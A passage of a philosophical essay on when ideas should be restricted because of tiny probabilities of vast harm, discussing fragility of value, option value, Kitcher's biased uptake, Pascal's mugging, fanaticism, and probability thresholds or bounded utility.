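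A narrow target also makes deliberate improvements more valuable. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. If the figure is exactly 10%, extinction would destroy a tenth of the value of the best future, while an idea that put the world on course for the best future would add the other nine tenths, so G would be nine times H. Assuming that restriction removes the same share of both chances, it would be justified only if the harm were more than nine times as probable as the benefit. That may well be the case, since an idea that good would be hard to find. But anyone who uses the narrow target to argue that q is small should accept that it also makes G large.

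### How fragile is human value?

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, the researcher Katja Grace questioned the evidence for fragility, focusing on the fear that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future. She noticed that the usual examples leave out an entire value, such as boredom or consciousness. That is like describing a face without mentioning nostrils. A machine-learning system that has studied many faces makes different errors, and usually produces something that looks very much like a face. Grace suspected that an AI that learned human values from examples would also get them only slightly wrong, and that this might preserve most of what matters.

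Grace also doubted that a bad start would be permanent. Companies, political processes and some individuals already pursue goals that conflict with most people's values, and laws, social pressure and campaigners restrain them. She argued that if AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its faults faster than its influence grows. Even if somewhat mistaken values eventually became permanent, she thought people today might still regard the result as a utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

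Both doubts also apply to ideas. Most new ideas change people's values only slightly, and people usually have time to notice the results. The argument for restriction is stronger for an idea that would take effect everywhere before anyone could respond.

A reviewer of Grace's post thought the debate was confused because "value is fragile" is incomplete. Fragility measures how sensitive an outcome is to a change, so whether value is fragile depends on what changes and what happens afterwards. Someone who imagines a single all-powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal will say that value is fragile, while someone who imagines many weaker systems overseen by people will say it isn't. They may agree about what is valuable and disagree only about how events would unfold.

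The reviewer also defended a version of Yudkowsky's claim that does not depend on AI. A good future uses a lot of resources in particular ways, and most other goals are best served by using those resources differently. So something has to keep steering events toward what people want, whether it is humanity or machines that share our values. On this view, an idea is especially dangerous if it could remove or weaken whatever is steering. A pathogen that kills everyone would do that, and so, perhaps, would a technique that let a small group take permanent control of the world. It is harder to see how a new theorem or a strange philosophical argument could.

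In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a general argument that small differences in values lead to very different futures. The best one he found involves a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they try hard to maximise it. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary situations because both developed in them. A powerful mind that maximises one set will search a vastly larger range of possibilities, where the two may disagree. The best outcome according to the slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right ones, than an outcome picked at random.

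Carlsmith did not think this argument was airtight, since someone would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also pointed out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life of bliss in a simulated world. A future built on their values would be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Taken far enough, the argument implies that most people's values would be disastrous by most other people's standards. It also implies that you should not trust even your own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might have changed your values.

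Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a machine that maximizes paperclips. But the conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants to restrict ideas because value is fragile. If a slight shift in values can ruin the future, every persuasive novel and political speech is a threat, and so is every argument for restriction. A more moderate view is that small differences matter only when an agent pursues its goals with extraordinary power and nobody can correct it. That view supports caution about ideas that would help create such an agent, but not a general presumption against ideas with large effects.

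### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A simpler reason to treat vast harms and vast benefits differently is that people can often still get a benefit they postpone, but they cannot undo extinction. Publication is also hard to reverse because an author cannot make everyone forget a paper, though an author who withholds it today can still publish it next year.

Option value, the advantage of keeping a choice open, can favour delay even when p·H and q·G are equal. Take the idea with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people and the same chance of saving them. Ignoring ordinary benefits and drawbacks, the expected value of publishing it now is zero, because 8,000 expected deaths cancel 8,000 expected lives saved.

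Suppose instead that the author waits a year while colleagues test the idea, then publishes unless the tests reveal a danger. The delay reduces the chance of the benefit by 1%. If the tests never raise a false alarm and always detect a fatal flaw, waiting saves 7,920 lives in expectation. If they detect the flaw only half the time, it saves 3,920, and if they never detect it, waiting loses 80. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the tests have more than a 1% chance of detecting the flaw.

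Option value therefore depends on learning something during the delay. It supports a delay with a plan for finding out whether the idea is dangerous, but gives much less support to a permanent ban. Option value also depends on the benefit still being available after the delay. A vaccine that arrives a year late does nothing for those who died in the meantime. When the benefit is preventing an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction, waiting also risks an irreversible loss, because the catastrophe could happen first.

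Counting permanence twice would be a mistake. If H includes all the future generations who would never exist, it already reflects that extinction lasts forever. Option value is an additional point about timing, and it would also apply to smaller harms.

Outcomes other than extinction might also be permanent. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that if human values disappeared they would not come back, because nobody would be left who wanted them back. For similar reasons, MacAskill suggests aiming for a society that can find its way to a very good future, without deciding now what that future should be. He thinks such a society would probably have very little existential risk, let many moral views flourish, and make its major decisions thoughtfully. Withholding a lethal recipe might help keep humanity's options open, but suppressing an unwelcome moral or political argument could close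 some of them.

### Biased uptake

People may also be more willing to accept or act on harmful ideas than beneficial ones. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher made this kind of argument about research into differences in natural ability between races or sexes.

Kitcher was writing against the view that science should never give way to moral or political concerns. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he calls people who hold something like this view "the scientific faithful". They believe that science has replaced old prejudices with important truths and should keep doing so without interference. Kitcher worried that in some fields prejudice affects what people take to be true.

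*Two Millian Arguments* describes Kitcher's case as resting on two asymmetries, which together bias research towards conclusions that threaten the freedom of disadvantaged groups. The epistemological asymmetry is that people in a prejudiced society too readily accept evidence that a disadvantaged group is naturally inferior, and too readily dismiss evidence that it isn't. The political asymmetry is that if people come to believe the group is inferior, they may withdraw support from it, but if the research points the other way, the group's situation may hardly improve.

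A study's expected harm can exceed its expected benefit even if good futures aren't rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a study is equally likely to support or undermine the claim that a group is inferior, and that people would believe 80% of supporting results but only 20% of undermining ones. If a believed supporting result did as much harm as a believed undermining result did good, the expected harm would be four times the expected benefit. If it did ten times as much harm, the expected harm would be forty times the expected benefit.

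Kitcher drew on John Stuart Mill's defense of free speech. In Kitcher's reading, the main purpose of free expression is to let people pursue their own idea of a good life, so research that takes this freedom away from some people can conflict with the reason for protecting research. The Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* adds that people whom scientists describe as naturally inferior may be less able to pursue their own inquiries. Limiting research that describes them this way could therefore give them a fairer share of the freedom to inquire.

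*The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* describes this as an obligation on researchers, who should refrain whatever results they expect. According to Mercer's critical account, *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, Kitcher considered concluding that researchers should stop, that universities should discourage the research, and that governments should ban it, but he endorsed only the first. According to the Carnegie Council's review, he thought a legal ban would strengthen the suspicion that someone was hiding an uncomfortable truth. In the inequality, p·H may be large for this research, but a ban could make s negative.

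One critic of Kitcher objects that informal pressure on scientists could have the same effect, since people may also ask why nobody will study a question. *Two Millian Arguments* gives a different response to Kitcher, based on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino. Longino holds that researchers can overcome bias by criticising one another's hypotheses and the background assumptions behind them. If she is right, more open criticism may reduce the epistemological asymmetry, whereas silence leaves existing prejudices unchallenged. But this would take time, and the public would have to listen to the critics as well as to the original study.

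The harms that worried Kitcher are fairly likely and limited in scale, so his argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A similar bias could make p larger than q for an idea with a remote chance of causing a catastrophe. One person might be able to misuse instructions for making a pathogen, while turning the same knowledge into a vaccine takes laboratories, trials, factories and millions of people willing to take it.

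The bias can also favor good ideas. In the 2010 LessWrong discussion, a user noted that readers vote good posts up and bad ones down, so more people read the good ones. The objector agreed and took this as a further reason not to delete posts. Voting probably reduces the harm from bad advice or confused arguments, because that harm depends on how many people read them. It protects much less against instructions that only one reader needs to follow to cause harm.

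## How vast stakes outweigh tiny probabilities

Someone who can show that an idea is more likely to do vast harm than vast good must still say how vast the harm might be, because the break-even probability falls as H rises. If H has no limit, then for any probability above zero, some harm is large enough to justify restriction. The general view behind this is known technically as fanaticism, the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good outweighs any certain good, and an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough harm outweighs any certain harm.

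### Infinite stakes and infinite averages

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that God exists, because believers might gain an infinitely happy afterlife. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the strength of the doubts doesn't matter. In the restriction inequality, an infinite H makes the break-even probability zero. A censor who saw one chance in a trillion that a heretical book would deprive a reader of eternal happiness could justify burning it, no matter how much good the book did.

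The "many gods" objection applies here too, since some other god might punish people who burn books. Both sides of the inequality are then infinite, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer. But the objection may not help much. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) argues that a higher chance of an infinite reward seems better than a lower one. If so, the censor's decision would depend entirely on which act was more likely to lead to eternal happiness, even if the difference was one in a trillion trillion.

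The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected payout, even though every prize is finite. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The player wins $2 if the first tails comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the average payout (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and the game has no maximum length. Someone who cared only about the average payout would pay any price to play, although the chance of winning more than $1,000 is just 1 in 512.

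Bernoulli discussed this game in the same paper as the St Petersburg merchant, and again answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. By his rule, the game is worth only $4 to someone who owns nothing else. But the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back unless utility has a ceiling. Bernoulli's answer is also hard to apply when lives are at stake, since many people think the thousandth death is as bad as the first.

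Suppose publishing an idea had a one-half chance of killing two people, a one-quarter chance of killing four, and so on without end. The expected number of deaths would be infinite, although every possible death toll is finite. If the toll cannot exceed the eight billion people now alive, the expected number is only about 34.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim refuses. The computer scientist Donald Knuth invented the arrow notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a tower of powers of three about 7.6 trillion layers high, and it has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

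Nobody would give this threat a high probability, but Yudkowsky worried that the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. He was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that halves the starting probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit (a one or a zero) in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe a very large number, so a mugger who isn't believed only has to add arrows to the number. If an extra arrow adds ten bits to the program, the threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims might go from 7.6 trillion to more than anyone could write down.

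*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the story into a conversation between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to take Pascal's wallet and return tomorrow with ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance of this at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal answers that the larger promise is much less believable, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. As long as his confidence falls at least as fast as the offers rise, a larger offer gives him no more reason to hand over his wallet.

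The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. That single probability covers promises of every size, so the mugger can choose the size afterwards. He offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. On average Pascal gains 100 days and loses one, so he hands over the wallet.

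A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* objected that refusing to pay is just as likely to save the victims. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that is even slightly true of muggers with magic powers, paying makes the deaths slightly less likely, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that is enough for expected utility to favor paying. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain where the reasoning went wrong.

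### A threat against publication

The same trick works against ideas. Suppose a journal is about to publish a treatment that will save a million lives, and someone writes to warn the editor that if the paper appears, beings outside our universe will torture 10⁴⁰ people. The editor thinks there is one chance in 10³⁰ that this is true. The expected number of victims is then ten billion, which is ten thousand times the number of lives the treatment would save, so under the inequality the editor should suppress the paper. An editor who put the chance at one in 10³⁵ would publish, but the writer could then raise the claimed number of victims to 10⁴⁵, which would bring the expected number back to ten billion.

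The letter's writer doesn't need to know anything about the paper. A company could send such a letter to stop a study of its product, and a government could send one to silence a critic. Someone who wanted the paper published could reply that withholding it will lead to the torture of 10⁴⁵ people, and the decision would then depend on who had written the larger number. One commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* complained that, with this reasoning, "anyone can yank my chain" by making a few unfounded claims about big enough numbers.

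As with the threat against LessWrong's moderators, ignoring such letters would discourage more of them. But that isn't enough reason for an editor who puts no limit on H, because the trouble a firm policy saves is finite and modest, while the letter concerns the torture of 10⁴⁰ people. The policy would have to make the torture itself less likely, which is one more tiny probability to estimate.

Honest people can mislead themselves by inflating the stakes. A worried researcher might imagine that an idea could harm thousands of people, then billions, then trillions of trillions of future minds. Each step makes the case for restriction look stronger, though the researcher has learned nothing new about the idea.

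### The devil's trades

The mugging involves magic and a probable liar, but Beckstead and Thomas describe a version in which the probabilities are known and everybody tells the truth. You are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of working and gives ten years if it does. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years, again lowering the chance by 0.1%, and keeps making offers of the same kind.

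| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | Just under 50% |
| 4,603 | 1 followed by 4,603 zeros | 1% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | About 2 in 10²² |

The last probability is 0.999 to the power of 50,000. Its natural logarithm is about 50,000 × −0.0010005 = −50.025, so the probability is about 1.9 × 10⁻²², which agrees with Beckstead and Thomas's figure of less than one in 10²¹. Each trade multiplies the expected number of happy years by 9.99, so someone who maximises that number will accept all 50,000 offers and then almost certainly die.

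A similar chain exists for harm. A 99.9% chance of ten years of misery seems worse than one year for certain, a 99.8% chance of 100 years seems worse still, and so on. By the end, a 2-in-10²² chance of an unimaginably long period of misery is worse than a certain year of it. A society that reasoned like this about ideas would give up any benefit, including all of medicine, to avoid a small enough chance of a large enough catastrophe.

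### Recklessness, timidity and going in circles

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. They call accepting the whole chain of trades recklessness, which is much the same as fanaticism and has stranger consequences than an early death. For a reckless person, the prizes in a game like the St Petersburg game can always be made so large that playing is better than receiving any prize the game could pay. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a talk about the paper, Thomas imagines two separate games of this kind, A and B. Whatever prize B paid, you would rather play A. It seems to follow that A is better than B, but by the same reasoning B is better than A.

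Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than a certain utopia, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite rewards are impossible, and have to divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to get infinite rewards. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and would continue as long as they had any doubt that it was hopeless.

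A timid person refuses one of the trades. People can justify this by ignoring probabilities below some threshold or by putting a ceiling on utility, but any version of timidity implies that, at some point, a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, however large. For example, a timid person might judge a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number at all. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that will save 1,000 people if someone draws the right raffle ticket, which has a 10% chance. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. They redesign it again to save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody.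 If each version was better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, and the timid judgement was wrong.

Timidity can also make distant events matter in odd ways. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, helping a billion people out of poverty might be almost worthless because things have gone so well in other galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas show that related problems arise even without such a limit. In the version about harm, there is some harm that a timid person would exchange for any greater one, as long as the greater harm was slightly less likely.

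You can also approve of every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that, for example, anyone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water should also rank tea above water. But then it is hard to say which ticket to choose if the devil offers all 50,001 at once, because each of the first 50,000 is worse than the next. If you also prefer the first ticket to the last, he can charge you a small fee to swap back and then start again. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this option, though they think it would be fair to take it more seriously in view of the other two.

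### A defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022) accepts the reckless conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. The paper compares two ways of giving away $2,000. You can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or you can fund research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the extremely distant future. The research has perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks that funding the research is better, and that it would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

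Many people find this absurd, but Wilkinson gives their reaction little weight because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to distrust the feeling that a one-in-a-million danger is negligible. They are weaker reasons to distrust the same feeling about one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, because ignoring a chance that small may not be a mistake.

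The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value is a good policy over a long series of choices, but that a human life is too short for that to apply to extreme gambles. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so the wins and losses can average out among them. This is plausible for one-in-a-million chances, but much less so for the devil's last ticket. If eight billion people each tried such a ticket every day for a million years, the chance of even one win would be about 1 in 1,800. Wilkinson adds that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many people making choices, in which case the reply would hold even for such tickets, but that is a large assumption to base a decision on.

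Wilkinson's positive case for fanaticism includes a dilemma for anyone who rejects it. Suppose you would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number. You might still give up saving one life for certain to take that chance, if it could save enough people. Your choices would then depend on scale, because multiplying everything at stake by 1,000 would reverse your decision even though the odds and proportions stayed the same. Or you might refuse to give up any certain gain for that chance, even an extra minute of life. Your judgements must then change abruptly somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty. There will be two almost identical probabilities such that a chance of saving a galaxy full of people at the lower one is no better than a chance of gaining a minute of life at the higher one.

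Another of Wilkinson's arguments involves events that nobody can change. If the value of the world is a total over all of history, every option includes uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt. Saving one life, the safe option, raises the total by one whatever happened in Egypt. If the uncertainty is wide enough, this barely raises the chance that the total will exceed any given level. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous gain can raise it more. The gamble is then at least as likely as the safe option to reach every level, and almost everyone agrees that this makes it better. So uncertainty about Egypt may require people who reject fanaticism to take a gamble they would otherwise refuse.

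Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, and that years of research could resolve it. Whatever the research found, you would go back to thinking the gamble was no better than saving one life. So you would prefer the gamble now, even though you know that learning more would change your mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

In reply, Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither the Indus Valley argument nor Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places persuasive, arguing that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism itself. Thomas's two games show how this can happen. The Indus Valley argument assumes that if you know you would prefer an option whatever you learned, you should prefer it already. Fanatics would always prefer game A once they learned what game B had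 paid, so by this principle they should prefer A now. But they should also prefer B now, so they can't follow the principle either.

The Indus Valley argument also works only if there is no limit to how bad the past might have been. If there is a worst way that history could have gone, only the safe option guarantees a total at least one life better than that, so the gamble no longer wins at every level. Someone who is sure that the ancient world contained a finite number of people, each of whom could suffer only so much, can avoid this argument but still faces the devil's trades and the problem of scale.

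### Muggings without magic

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic powers with claims about the long-term future. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the local ale also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint will save the human race. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion, and the rest of the story one chance in a million if the plague is real, so the chance that the whole story is true is one in a quadrillion.

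If a billion people at a time live on Earth for the billion years it may remain habitable, about ten quadrillion people will live in the future. The pint therefore saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later, before the billion years are up, and the mugger agrees to divide the figure by a hundred. The pint still saves a tenth of a life on average, or about 2,000 days, so Pascal buys the pint.

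The mugger then warns Pascal that nobody will need to threaten him in future, because every action has some remote connection with human extinction. Driving to one grocery shop might lead to a collision with an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal tries to balance this with a story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put an important politician in a rash mood. The mugger replies that the two stories are unlikely to be equally probable, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide where to shop.

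An editor choosing between publishing and withholding a paper would have the same problem as someone choosing between the shops. People can imagine a route to extinction from almost any discovery or almost any gap in our knowledge. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, if publishing were riskier than withholding by one in a quadrillion, that difference would outweigh nine lives that publication was certain to save. Nobody can measure such a difference, so the decision would probably depend on which story somebody happened to think of. Anyone who offers a remote story about the harm of publishing should at least look as hard for one about the harm of withholding.

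### Small and astronomically small probabilities

Many arguments about catastrophe involve much larger probabilities than the devil's last ticket or Wilkinson's positronium research. A one-in-a-million chance is about the chance of tossing 20 heads in a row, while the devil's last ticket is like tossing 72 in a row and the positronium research is like tossing 332.

The difference shows up when the risks repeat. If a million ideas each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, publishing them all would carry about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. If a million strangers each made Pascal the same promise as Bostrom's mugger, the chance that any of them would keep it would still be only about one in ten billion. A government that ignored every one-in-a-million danger could therefore expect to regret it eventually, but someone who ignored every such mugger would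 almost certainly never have reason to.

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, compares ordinary work on preventing catastrophes with voting. One voter has a very small chance of deciding an election, but people don't usually think they are being mugged when someone asks them to vote. They know how votes decide elections and can estimate the chance of a tie from past results. A biologist who worries that a paper will help someone build a weapon may also be able to describe the steps and roughly estimate how likely each one is, whereas the letter to the journal editor gives no steps.

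Rejecting the mugger therefore implies very little about how to treat a one-in-a-million risk. Opponents of fanaticism believe that some chances are too small to matter whatever the stakes, but they might set the threshold at one in a billion, or at one in 10³⁰. Thomas notes that even longtermism, roughly the view that the best choice usually depends on effects in the far future, might be true without recklessness.

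Accepting fanaticism doesn't settle much either. It implies that some harm is large enough to outweigh a probability of one in 10³⁰, but the deaths of all eight billion people alive would not be enough, because the expected loss would be less than a billionth of a second of one person's life.

Harder cases lie in between, and they often depend on how many future people count. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, which is serious even if we ignore later generations. At one in a quadrillion, the expected deaths among people now alive fall to less than a hundred-thousandth of a death, so almost the whole case for restriction depends on counting people who don't yet exist. Counting Balfour's ten quadrillion future lives raises the expected loss to ten lives, the same as the value of the first pint.

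## Ways to limit the weight of tiny probabilities

An editor who refuses to obey the letter about 10⁴⁰ tortured people has to reject some step in the calculation. The editor could treat a one-in-10³⁰ chance as zero, cap how bad any outcome can be, argue that a bigger threat is less probable in proportion to its size, or stop averaging utilities in the usual way. These changes also affect the weight given to more ordinary dangers, such as an idea with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, though not all in the same direction.

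### Ignoring very small probabilities

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg game, which he had invented. Someone who ignores every chance below 1 in 10,000 counts only the first 13 possible lengths of the game. Each adds a dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth about $13 to them.

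Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), collects several proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which reasonable men of that age ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37 for men, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks different people can reasonably use different thresholds. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith holds that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. Risk analysts call such risks "de minimis", and Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, note that ignoring them is common practice.

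If p is below the threshold, the left side of the restriction inequality is zero. Restriction is then never worthwhile if it has any downside, and the letter's writer cannot change the editor's mind by adding more zeros. Vast benefits with probabilities below the threshold also count as zero.

The choice of threshold can determine whether an idea is restricted. An editor who used Buffon's threshold would publish an idea with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, despite the 8,000 expected deaths. An editor who used Monton's would restrict it, because one in a million is two billion times his threshold. Monton's threshold would also let Bostrom's Pascal refuse the mugger, to whom he gave one chance in 10 quadrillion, but Balfour's Pascal would still have to buy the stranger in the pub a pint, because he gave him one chance in a quadrillion.

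Any sharp threshold also treats nearly equal probabilities very differently. Under Buffon's threshold, a 1-in-9,999 chance of killing everyone counts as about 800,000 expected deaths, while a 1-in-10,001 chance counts as none. Defenders can make the threshold vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it. If H has no limit, someone who uses Monton's threshold must still give up any benefit, however large, to avoid a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a bad enough harm.

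Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a less arbitrary reason for ignoring some small chances. Our evidence is usually too coarse for us to judge how probable a very improbable outcome is, so we sometimes have good reason to round its probability down to zero. This seems right for the letter, since the editor knows nothing that could distinguish a chance of one in 10³⁰ from one in 10³⁵. It is less convincing for a danger whose steps a biologist can describe and estimate.

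Ignoring a small risk completely is also a mistake when avoiding it requires no sacrifice. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, imagine two playground paints that differ only in that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. The safer paint is plainly better, but someone who treats the risk as zero has to call them equal. Likewise, an author who treats the risk from a dangerous and unnecessary sentence as zero has no reason to delete it. One answer is to use ignored risks as tie-breakers. This solves the paint case, though Kosonen shows that more complicated versions of the problem remain.

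### Risks that disappear when divided

Suppose a journal ignores chances below one in a million. It receives a paper with a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading someone to kill all eight billion people within ten years. This chance is above the threshold, so the journal counts the eight million expected deaths. Restricting the paper would halve that number but lead to ten other deaths, so the journal should restrict it.

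Now a reviewer lists the possible catastrophes by date. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so if the catastrophe is equally likely on each day, each date has a probability of about 1 in 3.65 million. All of these probabilities are below the threshold, so the editor sets them to zero. The calculation no longer includes the eight million expected deaths, and the journal should publish, although nobody has learned anything new about the paper.

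Kosonen discusses a possible repair, treating outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. This would work if a catastrophe were equally bad on every date, but one in ten years is slightly less bad than one tomorrow because everyone lives longer first. The 3,650 possible days therefore have slightly different utilities and still count as separate outcomes, so the danger is ignored again.

Beckstead and Thomas have a better repair, which they call tail discounting. The editor ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at either end whose combined probability is no greater than the threshold. Here the worst outcome is a catastrophe on the first day, the next worst is one on the second day, and so on. The first three dates have a combined probability of about 0.8 in a million, and adding the fourth takes the total over the threshold of one in a million. So the editor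 ignores three dates and counts the other 3,647, and the paper counts as almost exactly as dangerous as it did before the reviewer listed the dates.

Tail discounting still gives strange results near the threshold. Suppose there is a chance just below the threshold that 10⁸⁰ people will suffer for a year. Under this rule, that is no worse than a chance just above the threshold that one person will suffer for an hour.

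People who ignore small chances can also end up paying for something they already have. Kosonen's example concerns a closely related view, on which people ignore whatever they know won't happen. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for five correct numbers. You wouldn't swap it for one that pays a fortune for seven, because you ignore the chance of getting seven. But if you found out that you had five right, you would no longer know that you won't get seven, so you would swap. You can predict this now, and you now think the swap would be a mistake, so you pay someone not to offer it and thereby pay to keep your own ticket. An editor who ignores a remote danger is in a similar position if they already know that, once the first unlikely step towards misuse took place, they would wish they had withheld the paper.

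### Risks that add up

Small risks can also add up across separate decisions. If Buffon's 56-year-old man ignored a 1-in-10,000 chance of death every day for a year, he would be ignoring a 3.6% chance of dying that year, and would see no point in life insurance. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet has a negligible chance of hitting any particular person, but it will very probably hit somebody. Risk adds up in the same way when a million editors each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

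Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. If people apply the threshold to each decision separately, they may ignore a death that is almost certain. If they apply it to all their decisions together, they have to predict the combined effect of everything they and their successors will do. A regulator assessing a new chemical would need to know which other chemicals will be introduced in future, which nobody can know. Ignoring small risks would also no longer save effort, which was one of its attractions.

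A partial answer is for each person to consider what everyone in the same position is doing. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If the operators all ignore their own tiny chance, the asteroid hits. They should fire if they have a good chance of success between them, but an operator with the only system should not fire. The drawback is that an operator's duty depends on how many other operators there are, even if they are far away and beyond the operator's influence.

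This drawback seems tolerable for editors, who can agree on a common policy. But it means a threshold does little to justify ignoring one-in-a-million dangers, because the world has enough ideas for such dangers to add up. A threshold still justifies dismissing the letter, because the chance that even one of a million such letters was true would be negligible.

Some philosophers have tried to do without a numerical threshold. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal, which is not the same as improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against this proposal too.

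### A floor under utility

An editor can keep every probability, however small, and limit H instead. Bounded utility has an upper and a lower limit, so outcomes can always get better or worse, but by less and less as they approach either limit. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms behind expected utility require utility to be bounded, so this approach departs little from decision theory.

For example, suppose N deaths count as N / (1 + N/L), where L is the floor, measured in lives. If L is ten billion, a thousand deaths count as almost exactly a thousand. The deaths of everyone alive count as about 4.4 billion, and no number of deaths can count as more than ten billion. The same formula could apply to victims of torture, if we count each as at least one death.

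With this floor, the letter's 10⁴⁰ victims count as just under ten billion, and a one-in-10³⁰ chance of that harm counts as an expected loss of about 10⁻²⁰ of a life. Raising the number of victims to 10⁴⁵ makes practically no difference. In the restriction inequality, H cannot exceed L, so the break-even probability cannot fall below (f·B + C) / (s·L). If restriction halves the risk and f·B + C equals ten lives, this minimum is 20 / L. With L at ten billion, no catastrophe with a probability below one in 500 million can justify restriction, however severe it is.

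The position of the floor also decides how much extinction matters. Suppose that extinction would cost eight quadrillion lives, counting future generations.

| Floor, in lives | What extinction counts as | Approximate break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| One million | Just under one million | 1 in 50,000 |
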